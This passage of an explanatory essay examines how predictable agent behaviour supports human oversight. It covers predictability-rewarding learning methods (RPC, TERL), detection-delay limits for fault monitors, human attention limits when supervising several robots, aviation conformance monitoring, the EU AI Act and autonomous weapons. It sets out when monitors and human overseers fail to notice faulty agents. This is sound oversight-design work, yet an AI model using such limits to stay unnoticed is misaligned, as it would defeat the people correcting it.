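Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, took almost the opposite approach. Their method, RPC, penalizes an agent for every bit of information it takes from its observations that it could not already predict. Suppose a robot expects a door to be open with 90% probability. Finding it open gives the robot 0.15 bits of information. If the robot had thought the door equally likely to be open or shut, finding out would give it 1 bit. The agent can reduce the penalty by learning to predict better, or by behaving in ways that make its surroundings easier to predict.

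On a simulated walking task with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, RPC scored 3,562. The best alternative way of limiting information scored 1,978, and two others scored about 530. In a driving simulation, agents with a tight limit overtook fewer cars and left longer gaps, since handling close traffic takes a lot of information.

These agents also coped better with missing observations, a heavier body and a more slippery floor. When an adversary disturbed a four-legged robot, agents that used 3 bits or more per observation ended up on their backs, while those that used fewer stayed upright. An agent that relies on few details has fewer ways to fail when the details change. The main drawback is a lower reward in normal conditions, which the researchers think is probably unavoidable.

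Like PARL, RPC doesn't directly penalize the agent's own randomness, so an overseer who wants predictable actions may still need the designer to make the deployed agent always take its policy's most likely action.

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) describes a newer method, TERL, that directly rewards predictable actions. The agent earns more when a model can predict each action from the previous action and the situations before and after it. The researchers compared TERL with RPC and with SAC, a standard maximum-entropy method, on six simulated walking, running and balancing tasks, training each agent 20 times. The table shows the share of its normal reward that each method kept.

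| Disturbance | TERL | RPC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass halved | 75.5% | 73.7% | 69.7% |
| Body mass increased by half | 80.3% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| Strongest noise in actions | 90.1% | 90.7% | 89.1% |
| Strongest noise in observations | 78.8% | 79.9% | 77.7% |

The two methods that favor simple behavior did better than SAC in every row, though by only one or two points when the disturbance was noise. An agent can also have a high percentage and still perform poorly. On the humanoid walking task without disturbances, RPC scored 53, compared with 317 for SAC and 479 for TERL.

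TERL's movements were more regular by an independent measure, since an ordinary file-compression program shrank the records of them the most. TERL extends SAC and keeps its entropy bonus during training, so an agent can be rewarded for trying varied actions while it learns and still learn regular behavior. But TERL's model uses the situation after each action, which an overseer trying to predict that action doesn't yet have. You et al. acknowledge that predictable behavior would be a handicap in tasks such as poker, where an opponent could exploit it.

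### When the overseer has to give something up

If the danger is a change in conditions, the conflict with oversight is usually avoidable. Even a robot that needs several routes doesn't have to choose among them randomly if it can remember what it has tried, as in the example of the two alcoves. It can work through a fixed list, so its overseer will know which route comes next. The conflict remains for a robot without such a memory.

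An agent facing an opponent can't simply become predictable, but its overseer can have the schedule, which helps in the same way as a seed. If the patrol robot got stuck guarding the pharmacy every night, an overseer with the schedule would notice after an average of four nights. An overseer who knew only the 75% policy would need about 32 nights, with one false alarm per 10,000 nights.

The schedule has to stay secret from the thief. A thief who knew each night's draw would always go to the unguarded gate and take an average of 0.75 × $1,000 + 0.25 × $3,000 = $1,500. That is worse for the hospital than having no randomness and always guarding the pharmacy. If the chance that the thief learns the draw is q, the random patrol loses

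750(1 − q) + 1,500q dollars a night,

which exceeds $1,000 once q is above one-third. A hospital that has to share the schedule with dozens of people, any of whom might pass it on, could be better off with a fixed patrol. It could also release the schedule one night at a time, so that a leak would expose only that night.

The overseer also needs to know about legitimate changes to the schedule. *ARMOR Security for Los Angeles International Airport* (2008) describes an interface that lets staff occasionally adjust or override the software's schedule to suit local constraints. If staff didn't record those changes, an overseer comparing patrols with the original schedule would mistake them for faults.

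Some people who need to notice faults can't have the schedule. A visitor at the gate sees only what a thief would see, and so does an outside inspector whom the hospital doesn't trust with the schedule. The inspector can check old patrols once the hospital publishes past schedules, but until then, any randomness that makes the patrols harder for a thief to predict will also make the robot's faults harder for the inspector to recognize.

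## How much predictability oversight needs

Like most nurses, technicians and customers, an inspector who can't have the patrol schedule can judge the robot only by its visible behavior. A designer who wants these people to notice faults may have to limit how much the agent's behavior varies. Lorden's formula for the detection delay gives a limit, provided the designer can decide how many faulty actions before an alarm and how many false alarms are tolerable.

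### A limit on variation

With one false alarm per γ actions, the delay is about ln γ / D, where D is the divergence between faulty and normal behavior. If the delay may be at most d actions, then

D ≥ ln γ / d.

Suppose the hospital can tolerate 20 faulty actions and one false alarm per 10,000 actions. The divergence must then be at least 9.21/20, or 0.46 nats per action. Take the fault that makes an agent choose action B 30% of the time. An agent that normally chooses B 3% of the time just meets the requirement:

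0.3 × ln(0.30/0.03) + 0.7 × ln(0.70/0.97) ≈ 0.69 − 0.23 = 0.46.

An agent that normally chooses B 10% of the time is far outside the limit, since its overseer would need about 60 actions.

The limit depends heavily on which fault the designer wants to detect. If the fault raises B only to 15%, a healthy agent can choose B at most about 0.3% of the time. Requiring fewer false alarms lowers the limit less. Allowing only one per million actions reduces the limit for the original fault from 3% to about 1.3%.

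The limit applies only to actions that a fault would also produce. A designer would therefore do better to list the likely faults and make their symptoms rare in normal operation than to lower the agent's entropy overall.

In practice, the 3% needs a margin. The delay is an average, so some faults would last well beyond 20 actions. The overseer also has to establish the baseline first, which takes about 100 actions by the rule of three, even if the agent never chooses B.

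### When an action can't be undone

Twenty faulty actions may be tolerable if each one only delays a delivery. Suppose instead that each faulty action has a probability h of doing something irreversible, such as sending the robot down a staircase. On average, h × d irreversible actions will happen before the alarm, so the probability of at least one is at most h × d. If the hospital accepts a 1% risk per fault, d can be at most 0.01/h. The table applies this limit to the 30% fault, with one false alarm per 10,000 actions.

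| Chance that a faulty action is irreversible | Faulty actions tolerable | Divergence needed (nats) | Highest normal rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 13% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50 | 0.18 | 9% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 20 | 0.46 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 9.21 | none is low enough |

In the last row, no amount of predictability is enough, because even if a healthy agent never chose B, the overseer would wait about three actions for a faulty agent's first B.

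Anomaly detection comes too late when the first sign of a fault is an irreversible action. If a robot has gone east on every trip for a year and then drives down the stairs, its overseer has conclusive evidence of a fault, but only after the fall. The same is true of an agent whose first mistake is to delete a production database. A detector needs at least one faulty action to detect, so if a single action could do unacceptable harm, the designer has to restrict that action in advance. The hospital could put a gate across the stairs, and a company could withhold permission to delete data or require a person to approve each deletion.

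A restriction of this kind, like the Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained, works equally well for deterministic and randomized agents. But a gate on the stairs also stops the robot in the rare case where they lead to the only way out, and a person who approves 200 harmless requests a day may approve the harmful one out of habit. If approvers let through one bad request in 50, approval cuts the risk by a factor of 50 but doesn't remove it.

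Designers can sometimes make the action reversible instead. If an agent makes 20 payments an hour and the bank holds each one for an hour, an overseer who notices a fault within 20 payments can still cancel them all. A restriction can also help with detection. If a robot that is working properly never tries to go through a closed gate, a single push against the gate proves there is a fault, and the gate stops the robot before it does any harm.

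### How often a person has to look

The limits so far assume that the overseer sees every action. Software can do this, but a person watching several agents can't. In 1964, the psychologist John Senders applied the sampling theorem, a result from communications engineering, to people monitoring instruments. If the fastest component of a signal has a frequency of W cycles per second (the signal's bandwidth), an ideal observer can reconstruct the signal from 2W readings per second.

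Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, set out how much of a person's time this takes:

time per look = C + K log₂(A/E),

share of time = 2W × time per look.

Here A is the typical size of the signal's variation, E is the error the observer can accept, C is a fixed time for moving and settling the eyes, and K is the time needed to take in one bit. In older reaction-time data that they cite, people took 187 milliseconds to respond when only one signal was possible and 622 milliseconds when ten were, which puts K at roughly 0.13 seconds per bit.

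Suppose a supervisor watches hospital robots on a map. Each robot wanders around its planned path with a bandwidth of 0.05 cycles per second, so she has to look at it every ten seconds. If a look takes 1.5 seconds, each robot uses 15% of her time, and she can watch six. If the robots change course twice as often, she can watch only three. If they instead wander four times as far but change course no more often, each look takes about 0.26 seconds longer, and she can still watch five. By this model, more frequent changes in course take up much more of an overseer's attention than wider ones.

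Six robots would leave her almost no spare time. Senders and colleagues treat attention as a queue, in which one instrument waits while the observer reads another, and the observer can miss an important event during that wait. A standard queueing formula for demands that arrive at random gives an average wait of about 13 seconds when she is busy 90% of the time and about one second when she is busy 45% of the time.

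The model suits signals that change smoothly, such as a robot's position. It doesn't suit a robot that makes a fresh random choice at every junction, because the supervisor can't infer the choices she missed from the ones she saw.

Most real observers only need to know whether a signal has left its acceptable range, which Senders and colleagues call check-reading. They don't need to reconstruct the signal, and they can wait to look again until the chance that it has crossed a limit becomes too high. A steady robot that runs close to a staircase therefore needs more looks than one that varies a lot but stays far from any limit.

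### What people do when they watch dials

People matched the theory closely in a 1964 experiment but not in later ones, according to *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018). In the 1964 experiment, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. They looked at a dial 2.44 more times per second for each extra cycle per second of bandwidth, close to the predicted 2. In the later experiments, with six dials and five different students, the increase was only 0.61. These students looked at the fastest dial about half as often as the theory required, and at the slowest about three times as often.

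The two sets of dials had the same total bandwidth, so in theory each needed 2.4 looks per second. Based on the fitted lines, the students with four dials made about 3.1 looks per second and those with six made about 1.8. Splitting the same amount of movement among more instruments may make it harder to follow, although the four-dial group also had more training.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and modern eye tracking, and found almost the same slopes. The students pressed the key within half a second of a crossing only about half the time, and just 31% of the time on the slowest dial. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a pointer near its threshold as at one 45 degrees away, so they were reacting to the pointers and not just sampling at regular intervals. *Expectancy or Salience* (2023), a later replication, likewise found that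 both bandwidth and salience (how much something stands out) guide people's attention.

This suggests that active agents draw overseers' attention away from quiet ones, whose faults may then go unnoticed. Display layout can help. When Eisma and colleagues put the fastest dials in the middle of the screen, the slope rose to 1.00, compared with 0.44 when those dials were in the corners.

### How many agents one person can watch

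Overseers usually have to help their agents as well as watch them. Robotics researchers describe this work with two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops too far, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to understand its situation and give it instructions. The number of robots one person can handle, called the fan-out, is then

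fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

If a robot can work alone for 120 seconds and needs 30 seconds of help, one person can handle five. A later version adds the time robots spend waiting (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

With waits of 10 seconds, the fan-out falls to four. If the robot's odd-looking choices lead the operator to step in after 60 seconds instead of 120, it falls further, to 2.5, so one person can handle only two robots.

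In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots that collected objects from an unfamiliar maze. With small teams, people micromanaged, changing the robots' goals and routes when the robots seemed to behave erratically. The robots' choices weren't random, because they planned their paths by a fixed rule. But they revised their routes as they discovered more of the maze, and sometimes explored to look for a shortcut. An operator who doesn't know why a robot has turned around may interrupt it whether or not its policy is random.

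Teams did best with four to six robots. Larger teams collected slightly more objects but left more robots behind when time ran out. None of the formulas predicted this range consistently. The simple formula gave higher estimates when researchers measured larger teams, because busy operators left each robot alone for longer. The version that included waiting times gave steadier estimates, but they were too low. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), a similar study with 16 people, again found the best results with four to six robots. Three of the people given eight robots left some idle, but most tried to use all eight and did worse.

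These experiments measured how well people directed robots, not whether they noticed faults. Lorden's formula gives a separate limit for that. If a supervisor divides her time evenly among N agents, she sees one in N of each agent's actions, so detection takes N times as many actions. She can therefore watch at most

N = d × D / ln γ

agents. Suppose the hospital can tolerate 100 faulty actions by an agent with the 30% fault, and one false alarm per 10,000 actions she sees.

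| How often a healthy agent takes B | Actions she must see | Agents she can watch |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 30 |
| 1% | 12 | 8 |
| 3% | 20 | 5 |
| 10% | 60 | 1 |
| 20% | 330 | none |

The smaller of the two limits applies. If the fan-out is five, an agent that takes B 1% of the time is predictable enough, and making it more predictable would not let her take on more agents. At 10%, detection limits how many agents she can oversee. These counts are optimistic because they assume she keeps a perfect running total for each agent. If software reads the logs and keeps the totals, the detection limit almost disappears, and she spends her time investigating alarms.

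### Corridors in the air

Air traffic control has a well-developed way of overseeing machines that never do exactly the same thing twice. Wind, weight and small steering corrections make every flight different, so controllers expect an aircraft to stay within a corridor rather than follow an exact line. Comparing an aircraft's position with its cleared route is called conformance monitoring.

The corridor's minimum width depends on how accurately the aircraft can fly. Required navigation performance (RNP) is a standard for that accuracy. An aircraft that meets RNP 1 stays within 1 nautical mile of its intended path for at least 95% of its flight time. Its equipment must also monitor this accuracy and alert the crew if the aircraft can no longer meet the standard.

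Suppose the sideways error of an RNP 1 aircraft follows a bell curve, which makes its standard deviation about 0.51 nautical miles. If a fault makes an aircraft flying at 480 knots veer 10 degrees off course, it moves sideways at about 1.4 nautical miles a minute.

| Distance from path that triggers an alarm (nautical miles) | Chance that a healthy aircraft is outside at a given moment | Time for the faulty aircraft to get there from the center |
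|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 22 seconds |
| 1 | 5% | 43 seconds |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 65 seconds |
| 2 | 0.009% | 86 seconds |

A wider corridor reduces false alarms but delays detection. If another aircraft is flying a parallel route 5 nautical miles away, an alarm at 1.5 miles off course leaves about two and a half minutes before the faulty aircraft reaches that route. Planners can move the routes farther apart to gain time, but then fewer aircraft fit in the same airspace.

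When normal behavior varies less, a monitor can detect faults sooner without raising more false alarms. An aircraft that meets RNP 0.3 keeps within 0.3 nautical miles 95% of the time. Setting its alarm at 0.45 miles gives the same 0.3% chance of a false alarm as setting the RNP 1 aircraft's alarm at 1.5 miles, and the faulty aircraft reaches that distance in 19 seconds instead of 65. Checking heading as well as position can also make the alarm sound sooner, because a 10-degree turn changes an aircraft's heading well before it takes the aircraft out of the corridor.

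Conformance monitoring works only if the controller knows the current plan. A pilot who flies around a thunderstorm will look off course unless the controller has cleared the detour. The hospital could monitor random choices closely in the same way. Its robot could pick a corridor at random, announce the choice before reaching the junction, and then keep within half a meter of the announced route. The route would still vary between trips, but anyone who heard the announcement could check whether the robot was following it. The hospital would also have to check the announcement, for instance against a random seed, because a faulty robot might announce the wrong ward and then follow the announced route there.

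Aviation regulators can also require predictability either in how software runs or in where the aircraft ends up. A US rule requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically, whereas Required Navigation Performance (RNP) constrains the aircraft's position and lets the autopilot make different corrections on every flight.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is closer to RNP in this respect. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and biometric identification. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, watch for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", override its output, stop it safely, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation.

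None of this requires a system to give the same output every time. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be consistent in their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which a randomized system can be. The phrase "unexpected performance" is harder to interpret. It is more sensible to read it as behavior outside the range the provider has described than as every surprising action, which any randomized policy would produce constantly. On that reading, the provider of a randomized system should tell overseers how often each important action normally occurs.

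Article 14 doesn't set a maximum detection delay or false alarm rate. This is reasonable in a law covering so many kinds of system, but a provider could satisfy the wording with a dashboard and a stop button while normal variation hid the faults that mattered. A limit like the 3% in the earlier example would give an auditor something to test.

These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028, to those built into products that EU safety law already regulates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

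### Unpredictable weapons

The AI Act exempts military systems, where the argument for predictability is stronger. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on unpredictable ones, meaning those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and a commander can't do either without foreseeing what a weapon will hit. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on targets, area and duration of use, and scale of attacks, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene.

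Oversight requires predictable effects. Suppose a drone picks its approach route at random to avoid air defenses, but can strike only one radar station that a commander has identified. The commander can predict the drone's effect without knowing its route. Another drone might follow a fixed rule, attacking every vehicle with a certain heat signature, and always do the same thing given the same sensor readings. Its effects could be much harder to predict, because its commander may not know whether an ambulance with that signature will drive into the area. Deterministic software doesn't remove that uncertainty, but a smaller area and a shorter mission would reduce it.

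States have not agreed on binding rules on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, they met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular types of arms and whose member states decide by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it will be binding. The conference's president defended the compromise as a significant step forward, but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

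The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. It has also insisted that the talks balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. Its legal argument has some force, since the laws of war already prohibit attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires. Most participating governments replied that these laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* is a count by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty. Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

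The opposing states may also want predictable weapons. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for realistic testing to show that the weapons function as anticipated, even against opponents who adapt. Much of the disagreement is about who should decide when a weapon is predictable enough, and whether that decision should bind everyone. Existing law leaves the decision largely to each state's reviewers, who have no agreed figure for how often a weapon may do something its commander didn't foresee.
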